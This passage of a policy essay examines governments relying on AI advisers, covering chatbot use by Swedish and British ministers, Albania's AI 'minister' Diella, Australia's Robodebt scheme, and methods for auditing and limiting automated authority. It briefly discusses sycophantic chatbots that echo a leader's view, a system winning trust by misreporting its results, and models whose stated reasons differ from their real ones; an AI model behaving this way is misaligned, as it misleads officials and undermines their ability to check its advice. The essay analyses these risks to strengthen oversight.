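Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used chatbots at work, including ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat. He said he used them for a second opinion, asking what others had done in a similar case or whether he should think the complete opposite. After criticism in the Swedish press, his spokesman said Kristersson did not give the chatbots sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, said Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT and warned that relying on AI for simple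 things could lead to overconfidence in it.

In March 2025, *New Scientist* published questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. The magazine had obtained them under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said that he did not use ChatGPT as a substitute for advice from officials.

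These queries carry very different risks. If Kyle had followed the advice on podcasts uncritically, at worst he would have given a dull interview. A definition of antimatter is easy to check. The question about small businesses is closer to policy, because a minister who accepts a chatbot's diagnosis has already narrowed the solutions they will consider. But civil servants also work on that question, and ChatGPT's list of plausible reasons would be only one contribution among many.

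Neither man had done what Miller proposed. Kristersson said he asked for a view to compare with his own, and Kyle's queries show that he was looking for information. Their use of chatbots shows that a head of government can start consulting one without a contract, a vote or a test of its competence for the task, but it is not evidence that leaders defer to AI.

In the 2024 survey by IE University, 74% of public servants were concerned about the misuse of AI in elections, compared with 40% of Europeans overall. But someone who worries about AI-made propaganda may still trust a chatbot's summaries of her briefing papers.

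### When a second opinion turns into deference

How often a leader consults an AI does not show whether he defers to it. A prime minister might ask a chatbot about every bill and reject half of its advice, or ask only once, about a war, and do as it suggests. The risk depends on whether he would notice if the answer were wrong.

The distinction affects the quality of decisions. Suppose a minister answers 70% of a series of yes-or-no questions correctly, and so does a chatbot whose errors are independent of hers. The two will agree on 58% of the questions, and when they agree, they will be right about 84% of the time (0.49 / 0.58). On the other 42% they will disagree, and each will be right half the time.

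If the minister always adopts the chatbot's answer, she will still be right 70% of the time, so deferring to it doesn't improve her accuracy. If she instead treats each disagreement as a sign that she should investigate, and finds the right answer in 80% of those cases, her overall accuracy rises to about 83%.

Now suppose that the chatbot is sycophantic and simply repeats the minister's view on 60% of the questions, while answering the rest as before.

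| | Independent chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which the two agree | 58% | 83% |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 84% | 74% |
| Minister's accuracy if she investigates disagreements | 83% | 75% |

When a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a leader, its agreement is barely a better guide than her own judgement. But it will agree with her much more often than a chatbot that isn't sycophantic, and she may find its agreement just as reassuring. This is a concern for leaders who use ordinary commercial chatbots, because the one that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was sycophantic. Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the complete opposite is a sensible defence, but a leader would do better still to hide his own preference from the chatbot.

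A leader who uses a chatbot for a second opinion can also end up consulting it first. If a minister is short of time and asks the chatbot before she reads her officials' advice, its answer will shape what she looks for in that advice. If she reads the advice and forms a view first, she has something to compare the chatbot's answer with.

The public would have difficulty telling these cases apart. Voters in Cheyenne could reject Miller because he announced that he would obey a chatbot, but a minister can do the same without telling voters. Kyle's queries became public only because a journalist asked for them, and they do not show what he did with the answers.

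## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would join his cabinet and help rid public tenders (competitions for government contracts) of corruption. No government had given an AI system that rank before. Sweden's prime minister and Britain's technology secretary had consulted chatbots, but without giving them any official role. By the Albanian government's count, Diella has since handled millions of exchanges with citizens, but there is no known record of it deciding a tender.

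### From help desk to cabinet

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a help service on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for public documents and services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the portal, built Diella with Microsoft. According to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*, Diella runs on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's language models. AKSHI wrote the workflows and scripts that guide the model's replies.

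Diella's first version answered typed questions. A later one added a voice and an avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress. When someone describes the document they need, the model directs them to the right service, and the portal's software issues the document. By mid-2025, reports credited Diella with helping people obtain more than 36,000 documents. The figure doesn't show how many of those people needed the chatbot to get their documents.

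The government had already been using AI since 2023 to speed up the translation and consolidation of legislation and to review procurement, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law. Albania's hope of joining the European Union by 2030 gave the government a pressing reason to want help. Zweers, Bechev and colleagues (2025), in *Albania's EU Accession Sprint*, count more than 500 laws and decrees that the country must adopt and carry out within two years. The EU also expects it to reduce corruption.

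Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet on 11 September 2025. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), quotes his promise of "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption".

Accounts of Diella's role differed from the start. GovInsider reported that Diella would eventually handle all the government's procurement decisions. But Briefly's *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption* quotes Rama as saying that it would not be responsible for "making final decisions", only for processing data and supplying fast answers. On Rama's account, Diella would advise the officials who award contracts, and they could still favour a friend.

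### The appeal of a machine that has no cousins

In an interview quoted by Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama argued for Diella by saying that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where fair and transparent dealings are difficult. His account of the problem is sensible. In a country of 2.3 million people, an official who compares bids may well know one of the bidders, and any freedom to interpret the rules leaves room for a favour.

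MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* describes how AI might help by standardizing procedures, which would leave officials less discretion and make it harder for patronage networks to steer contracts. It quotes Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, who said that if Diella could serve that goal, "it's worth exploring".

People might trust Diella regardless of how fluent it is, because they believe, correctly, that it has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. But a lottery can't take a bribe either, and few people would use one to choose who builds a hospital. Choosing well requires knowing what a fair price is and which company can finish the work.

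People with their own interests still write the model's instructions, set the criteria for each contract, and supply the information in the bids. Bidders could also try to manipulate the model directly, much as customers talked Anthropic's shopkeeping agent into discounts.

### Who answers for the minister

Diella is called a minister, but President Bajram Begaj did not list it in his decree approving the 16-member cabinet on 15 September. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". According to DW, the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told the broadcaster that an AI minister therefore has no constitutional basis.

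Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. A year later, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, found that there was still no named person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. It also reported a Constitutional Court case about Diella.

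EFE's finding and the decree can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Rama is responsible for setting up the system and keeping it running, but that does not determine who would sign Diella's assessment of a particular bid, or whom a losing company could hold responsible for an error in it.

Other Albanian rules do little to fill the gap. The Albanian Helsinki Committee (KShH) and the research organisation SCiDEV (2025) examined the rules that bear on public uses of AI, including procurement and data protection laws. They concluded that these rules offer technical guidance without clear legal duties, and provide no mechanism for oversight, accountability or assessing effects on human rights. The EU's AI Act treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk and calls for human oversight, but it does not yet bind Albania.

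Rama has since stated a stricter principle than the one in the president's decree. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. He argued that every decision affecting the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer.

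This principle is hard to combine with the original promise. If a named official must approve each of Diella's choices, that official can also reject them, which restores the discretion Diella was supposed to remove. But nobody can fairly be held responsible for choices that nobody can reject. A government can reduce the conflict by making officials explain publicly why they overruled the system, but then the protection against corruption comes mainly from public scrutiny of those explanations rather than from the system.

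### Twenty-five minutes in parliament

On 18 September 2025, parliament met to debate the new government's programme, and Rama gave part of his speaking time to a video of Diella. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he justified this by pointing out that the decree made him responsible for the virtual minister.

In the video, the avatar asked members to "judge me not by my origin, but by my function". It also appealed for sympathy rather than making an argument, saying that critics had hurt it by calling it unconstitutional. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Eighty-two members of Rama's Socialist Party voted for the government, and the opposition did not vote. Gazment Bardhi, leader of the opposition Democratic Party's group, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy".

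Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used Diella to create a second centre of attention. The opposition disputed the legitimacy of the May election but ended up arguing about an avatar. If he is right, the video diverted attention without convincing anyone in the chamber. But the opposition was partly responsible, because it could have stayed and debated the programme.

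Judging Diella by its function is fair, but a video message could not show how it would perform that function. DW found in October that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or how humans supervise it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system".

Later that month, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning AI assistants for members of parliament. The number matches the seats his Socialist party holds in the 140-seat parliament. The plan could matter more than the ministerial title, because members who consulted such an assistant every day might come to rely on its judgement, and voters would find this reliance much harder to see than an avatar.

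### House arrest and a lawsuit

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) announced that AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a January 2026 *New York Times* article, reports that prosecutors linked the two to a criminal organisation accused of using threats to manipulate tenders. It adds that they had not yet been formally charged, and that Rama responded, "we have to wait and see".

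Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, went further than the prosecutors and called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. The published accounts of the investigation concern other contracts of the agency that built Diella, and do not show that anyone created the chatbot to hide them.

Diella has the face and voice of Anila Bisha, a popular actor with a 40-year career, who had agreed to lend them to the assistant on e-Albania. In February 2026, Bisha sued the government at the Administrative Court in Tirana, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Ta Nea reports that she asked for €1 million and said she had never consented to a ministerial role. The government denied misusing her likeness. By early March, the court had refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the main case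 to proceed.

Bisha said strangers now called her Diella and took her for a member of the government. If so, some people connected the minister with a familiar performer more readily than with software. Research on elections suggests that voters respond to candidates' faces, and Albania's government could choose a face the public already knew. Any trust Diella gained this way would not be evidence that it could judge a bid.

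### What the prosecutors allege

According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency, AKSHI, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, published a detailed account of the case in August 2026.

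Sources disagree about whether the director has been indicted. *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, published by The Albanian Mechanism, a newsletter strongly critical of Rama, says she was arrested and indicted in December 2025. OCCRP later reported that prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two technology company owners, but that none of them had been indicted and the investigation was continuing. No court had therefore found the allegations true.

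OCCRP also reported that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and EFE found no sign that anyone had misused Diella. Some people worry that corrupt developers could have altered its code, but nobody has published evidence that they did. Even so, an agency whose leaders face such charges is poorly placed to guarantee that the system is impartial.

The Albanian Mechanism describes the alleged method. Officials wrote a contract's terms to suit a chosen company. They classified some contracts as secret so that bidders needed a security clearance, and disqualified those without one. The winner charged an inflated price and passed the surplus to other companies through false invoices. According to the prosecutors, the group controlled the process from drafting the terms to announcing the winner.

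If the allegations are accurate, an impartial system that only compared bids might not have stopped the scheme. Suppose three companies offer the same computers for €2 million, €2.2 million and €4 million, and the terms require a clearance that only the third company holds. The system would correctly reject the two cheaper bids, and the public would pay twice the lowest price. If a kidnapper forced a rival to withdraw, the system would record only the withdrawal.

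A system with a wider task could compare each price with those of earlier contracts, or flag a condition that leaves only one eligible bidder. But it would then have to report any problems in tenders run by AKSHI, which also runs Diella. According to The Albanian Mechanism, AKSHI has answered directly to the prime minister's office since 2017.

The investigation counts in Albania's favour, because running the government's flagship project did not protect the officials in charge of it. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, reports that Rama presented their exposure as proof that his anti-corruption reforms work. His claim has some merit, since SPAK dates from 2019, when he was already prime minister. Zweers and colleagues write that the public respects SPAK and that it has prosecuted senior figures from both the government and the opposition, although its independence is not yet secure.

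However, human investigators achieved this success. The Albanian Mechanism traces the file to police reports from 2023 onwards about smuggling, an Italian drugs case and a kidnapping, along with the contracts at AKSHI. Secret recordings of meetings also supplied evidence. Most of this would not appear in the documents that a tender system would process.

### An improvement that nobody had measured

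Diella's most impressive endorsement seems to rest on a misreading. According to Koha's summary of the *New York Times* article, experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations found in December 2025 that the AI ministry had increased the efficiency and impartiality of tender decisions. The council is one of four think tanks behind the paper by Zweers and colleagues, which notes that no country before Albania had appointed an AI minister and gives the purpose as "to enhance the efficiency and impartiality" of the government's procurement decisions. The phrase states an aim, and the paper offers no figures on tenders before and after the appointment.

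According to the rest of the sentence, Albania's compliance with EU standards "remains uneven". The paper draws on a visit to Tirana from 5 to 7 October 2025, three weeks after the decree. Even if Diella had been judging bids by then, it would have been too early to compare the results. DW reported later that month that there was no evidence Diella had a real decision-making role.

The paper's examples also suggest that even a perfectly fair system for judging bids cannot affect deals that never go to tender. Albania bypassed its procurement procedures when it granted special investor status to a company owned by Jared Kushner, the US president's son-in-law, for a luxury resort.

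In the simple model of trust described earlier, a system could win public trust by misreporting its own results. Diella could win trust without doing this, because a statement of purpose was presented as a finding by the time it appeared in the press. Readers of Koha could reasonably have believed that independent experts had measured an improvement.

### The record by late 2026

The most recent account of Diella's work comes from the government. By November 2026, 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* had reported on a video in which the avatar introduced a reform to centralise public procurement. According to the script, Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped issue over 160,000 documents. It gave a current figure of about 20,000 interactions a day, following the release of a version that lets people describe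 what they need in ordinary language, then opens the right service and helps prepare the document.

If these figures are right, many Albanians now use Diella, and its daily use is about four times the average since launch. That suggests Diella is useful, but an interaction may be a single question, and the total does not show how many people got the help they wanted.

The role in tenders that the video described was much smaller than the one promised in September 2025. The video said Diella's task was to help transform public procurement, and did not claim that it had decided any contract. In August, IntelliNews had reported that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. A month later, EFE found that Diella's role was still unclear and that officials had barely drafted the technical specifications.

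| Subject | Promised or announced | Documented |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders | "100% free of corruption" with Diella's help | No known tender decision by November 2026 |
| Public services | Easier access through conversation | Over 3 million interactions, by the government's count; the portal issues the documents |
| Scrutiny | Diella's decisions can be audited | No details of data, code or human supervision by October 2025 |
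| Office | A seat in the cabinet | A decree that makes Rama responsible for the system |

### How well the case fits the scenario

Rama already led a party with a comfortable majority and could give Diella the title of minister himself, so the system did not have to win the position through its own persuasiveness. Victor Miller, by contrast, needed the voters of Cheyenne to accept his chatbot. Most of the persuasion in Albania came from Rama, who was promoting his government as much as Diella.

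Some members of the public were also skeptical. The Greek outlet Reporter quoted social media users who predicted that even Diella would become corrupt in Albania and that the stealing would continue. Telegrafi marked the first anniversary of the appointment with *Bilanci njëvjeçar i Diellës*, a satirical column in Diella's voice, which joked that the minister had done no work apart from talking. Posts and satire are no substitute for a poll, but together with the uproar in parliament they show that the claim that Diella was incorruptible met considerable resistance.

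The scenario also requires bad decisions, and there are none to examine because Diella has not awarded any contracts. For the same reason, its year in the cabinet is not evidence that an AI can run procurement well. Diella would also be easy to remove, because little seems to depend on its ministerial role. Even on e-Albania, where people do rely on Diella, the portal's own software issued the documents.

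The case fits this risk best in how a claim about performance became a basis for authority. Rama promised a perfect result and gave Diella the title of minister before the government had published any measure of how well the system judges bids. Albanians who doubted him had good reasons, based on their experience of Albanian politics, but they had no more data on Diella's judgement than those who believed him.

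That could change if the procurement reform gives Diella a real part in choosing suppliers. Losing companies would then be among the first to notice poor judgement, because they know their own bids and have money at stake. They could expose it only if they received the reasons for the decision and could appeal without fear. According to the prosecutors, at least one entrepreneur who appealed against AKSHI's tenders could not do so without fear.

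## How the gap could be detected and limited

Diella has made no known decisions on tenders, so nobody can test its record. Australia's Robodebt scheme has an extensive record. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated calculation to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits, and many of the debts were wrong or did not exist. The scheme used a fixed formula rather than persuasive AI, and ministers and officials did the persuading. But it shows how long an official system can stay in use despite strong evidence that it is failing, and which checks eventually worked.

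### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures from their employers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in a government scheme to recover benefit overpayments, describes how the scheme combined the two. The scheme divided a person's annual pay by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the welfare department asked them to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they could not.

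Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation that it works particularly badly for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide. He warned about averaging in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

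The Department of Human Services, which ran the Robodebt scheme, had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but the department should have stopped the plan until it had checked whether they were.

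### Who raised the alarm, and why officials kept going

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in January 2015 one of its officials strongly advised against the plan. Human Services kept the plan and removed the references to averaging from its proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 said the government would not change how it assessed income.

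The warnings continued after the launch. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. By then, the press and welfare groups were complaining too. In March 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions ruled in one person's case that averaging was unlawful because it provided too little evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal but kept averaging other people's incomes. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many other tribunal decisions against averaging also failed to end it.

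Officials persisted in large part because the government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. The Attorney-General's Department describes staff as under intense pressure to deliver them. In these conditions, bad news was often not passed on. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the 2,600 people the Department of Human Services tried to contact did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department but never sent it to her. In 2017, the department hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme but never took delivery of its critical report. In 2018, the Department of Social Services paid a law firm for draft advice on income averaging and never had it finalised.

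The best early chance to stop the scheme came in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated it. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the plan. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report accepted that the scheme was lawful, and both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme.

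In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman and the other by intentionally misleading colleagues at Social Services in 2015. It cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. AAP reports that Morrison said he had relied on departmental advice that was wrong. The earlier inquiry had criticised him for not asking why the department's legal position had apparently changed. A minister who follows an AI system's advice could offer the same defence and face the same criticism.

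### What stopped the scheme

Lawsuits by two recipients led the government to get legal advice on averaging, which internal warnings had failed to do. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it within days and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. But it now had to ask government lawyers about her chances, and in March they advised that she had good prospects of winning. Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June. In September, the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. That opinion took five weeks to reach the responsible minister.

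On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. Later that month, it agreed to court orders in Amato's favour. The prospect of losing in court was enough to make the government concede without a judge having to decide the question after a contested hearing.

By then, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The scheme also lost the government A$565 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department, which puts its savings at A$406 million and its costs at A$971 million. Families of some recipients who died by suicide blamed the scheme's demands.

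The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023, three years after the scheme had closed, but it established who had known what. It received over 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, whereas the Ombudsman had relied heavily on the departments' own assurances.

The courts were effective because each false debt harmed a particular person, who had her own records of her earnings and a legal right to sue. If an AI system gave poor advice on economic policy, there would be no such claimant, because everyone would be slightly poorer and nobody could prove in court how much they had lost. Detecting that kind of failure requires someone to plan the measurements in advance.

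### Tracking trust and results separately

The most direct way to find a gap between persuasion and performance is to measure trust and results repeatedly, from different sources, and check whether they diverge. In an office that uses an AI adviser, how often officials accept its recommendations is a fair measure of trust. It is better than a questionnaire because many people in experiments by Jones and colleagues followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable. To measure results, an outside body can rework a random sample of cases by hand.

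Suppose that 75% of a system's recommendations are correct. If officials accept 70% of all its recommendations, they could be rejecting every wrong one. A year later, the system is no more accurate, but officials accept 90%. They must now be accepting at least 15 wrong recommendations out of every 100 the system makes, which a survey of their opinions would not reveal.

The office could also insert deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the officials catch, provided someone intercepts the rest before they take effect. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

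This method fails if the measure of results comes from the system itself. Human Services announced in 2017 that about 80% of the initial letters it had sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, but the true rate could have been much higher. The 80% included any false debts that averaging had produced, so it could not show how often people owed money.

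Some results arrive late, and until they do, even frequent measurement cannot show whether trust has diverged from them. Trust can also rise for good reasons that the chosen measure misses, such as faster service. A divergence is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system won trust through persuasion.

### Judging decisions without the explanations

A second method tests how much of a system's appeal comes from its arguments. Researchers give the system and experienced officials the same files on past cases and have them decide each one. A clerk rewrites all the decisions in one format and removes the reasons. One group of judges then chooses the better decision in each case without knowing who made it, and another group does the same with the explanations attached.

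If judges prefer the system's decisions in 45% of cases without explanations and in 65% with them, the explanations raise the rate by 20 percentage points. Some of that increase may be legitimate, because a good explanation can point out a fact in the file that the judges had missed. To find out, someone has to check the claims in the explanations and see whether the increase comes mainly from cases where those claims were true.

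The comparison also depends on the judges having enough evidence to choose well. The method works best on past cases whose outcomes are known, though the system's training data may then include those outcomes. It also works better for decisions with a simple form, such as granting or refusing a permit, than for a budget, which is hard to understand without reasons.

Stripping the explanations makes sense only in a test. In actual government, people need reasons in order to challenge a decision.

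### Sealing forecasts and scoring them

Before a policy starts, a system that can explain away any result should have to give probabilities for events that anyone can verify later, such as hospital waiting lists falling below a certain number by June. An outside body, such as a national audit office, would store the forecasts so that nobody could revise them, and score them when the date comes.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that a system gives each of ten events a 90% chance and six of them occur:

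(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33

| Probability given to each of ten events | Score if six occur | Score if nine occur |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When six events occur, the confident system scores worse than someone who says 50% every time, which requires no knowledge. A forecaster who knew no more than the system but gave only 60% each time would have scored 0.24. The score therefore penalises the confident tone that may impress a minister.

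Ten forecasts are enough to expose gross overconfidence. If a system's 90% forecasts came true 90% of the time, and the events were unrelated, there would be only about a 1% chance that six or fewer of the ten came true. But ten forecasts are too few to confirm that a system is reliable. If its 90% forecasts came true only 70% of the time, there would still be about a 15% chance that nine or ten of them came true.

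A system can also earn a good score by forecasting things that are nearly certain. The outside body should choose the questions and put the same ones to human forecasters and rival systems, so that all are tested at the same difficulty. Officials might also try to improve the figure being forecast without fixing the problem it is meant to measure. Predictions about rejected policies would still go unscored.

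### Randomising authority across districts

A government can learn what would have happened without the system by giving it authority in some districts, chosen by lottery, and not in others. With enough districts, the two groups should be similar in everything except whether the system has authority.

The number of districts needed follows from the size of the effect. Take the earlier example of a policy that lowers growth by 0.5 percentage points when results vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each group provides n yearly results, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2 × √(2 / n). For the effect to equal two standard errors:

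0.5 = 2 × 2 × √(2 / n), so √(2 / n) = 0.125 and n = 128

Each group therefore needs 128 district-years, for example 32 districts for four years, which makes 64 districts across the two groups. A single country in the earlier example needed 64 years. About half of trials of this size would miss the effect by chance. With twice as many districts, about 80% of trials would detect it.

These figures assume that results are independent, but a district that does badly one year often does badly the next. If the four yearly results from one district have a correlation of 0.5, each group needs 2.5 times as many districts, or 80 instead of 32. Researchers can offset part of this increase by comparing each district with its own results from before the trial.

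A country can compare AI-run districts with human-run ones for school timetables or benefits administration, but not for its interest rate. Officials in the human-run districts may consult the same chatbot on their phones, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Results from four ordinary years would be weak evidence of how the system would handle a crisis.

### Limits on what the system may decide

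Detecting a gap helps only if someone can then reduce the system's authority. The simplest precaution is to extend that authority in stages. A system might begin by advising on decisions that officials can reverse and whose results appear within weeks, and receive more power only after it passes a test fixed in advance. Its record on one kind of task should not count towards authority over another, so good admissions forecasts should not earn it a say over pensions. Staging can become a formality, as it did in the Robodebt pilot, when Human Services expanded the scheme despite a worrying result from a small group.

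An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the people who want the system to continue, because the system's authority lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it. Terms of office do this for human leaders, but an AI system has no term unless someone sets one. Legislatures may renew such powers out of habit, though, and a state that can no longer do the work without the system has little choice but to renew them. One remedy is to require officials to run the office without the system for a few weeks before each vote.

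People affected by a decision also need to be able to appeal to a human who can change it. Robodebt's victims had that right, and some of them won. But if an office wrongly charges 1,000 people and 20 of them appeal and win, officials can treat these as 20 isolated mistakes and miss the fault behind all 1,000. Appeals limit a faulty system only if someone looks for the pattern in them. The inquiry therefore recommended that officials tell senior staff about significant tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings with wider implications.

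### Audits, rivals and people who can still do the work

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn of "unauditable authority", in which the opacity of AI, the volume of its decisions and barriers to access together overwhelm existing oversight. Volume is the easiest to deal with, because a random sample of 400 decisions estimates the error rate to within about 5 percentage points, whether the system made 10,000 decisions or 10 million. Access depends on the law. The Robodebt inquiry recommended legally requiring departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Opacity is harder, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Auditors can partly get around this by changing one detail of a case, such as the applicant's postcode, and seeing whether the decision changes.

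Rival AI advisers can catch errors that a single system would repeat everywhere. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy from several AI suppliers and keep records of decisions. Disagreement between systems is more informative than agreement, since models trained on similar text may share a mistake. However, officials may side with whichever system argues better. A rival should report to the legislature as well as the department, because a department that dislikes a report may shelve it, as Human Services did with PwC's.

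All of these measures depend on people who understand the subject. The lawyers at Social Services recognised the flaw in Robodebt because they knew welfare law, and Taylor recognised it because she knew how a debt should be investigated. An office can preserve such knowledge by having staff decide a random share of cases, perhaps 5%, without the system. These cases cost more, but they also provide the comparison that auditors need.

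Finally, neither the system nor the organisation that runs it should ever be the main source of information about the system's record. A statistics office or auditor should collect the results directly from citizens, courts and accounts. In Albania, this rule would require someone other than AKSHI to check Diella's record.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for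 AI built into regulated products.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so it would probably cover a European Robodebt that used AI. The list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote. General policy advice to a minister is not on the list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply when a prime minister asks a chatbot about a tax reform.

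Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain uses of AI, including subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would be difficult to apply to a chatbot that persuades people with many factual claims, some of them accidentally wrong, because there may be no intent to deceive and the harm from one mistaken political opinion is hard to show.

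Data protection law goes further for individual decisions. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a decision may still count as automated if an official signs whatever a system recommends. But the right belongs to the person the decision is about, so it can't be used to challenge a national budget.

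Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly criticise current rules in general for mostly addressing harm to individuals and particular uses of AI, with few tools for assessing effects on whole institutions. Australia's reforms are also narrower than the inquiry wanted. The inquiry recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. A privacy law passed in 2024 requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in significant automated decisions. This tells people that a computer is involved but doesn't give experts a way to check whether its decisions are right.

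### Whether human oversight works

Many of these rules assume that a person who checks a machine will catch its errors, but Robodebt suggests that they may not. After the criticism of early 2017, the minister required a manual step before the system used averaging to calculate a debt. Over the next three financial years, the scheme still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The staff's job was to apply the averaging rule, which was itself the problem.

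Experts can be misled too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists assessed about 82% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, they assessed about 46% correctly, and inexperienced radiologists about 20%. Unlike the students in the trust experiments, the radiologists were working in their own field. Their professional knowledge helped but was far from enough to solve the problem.

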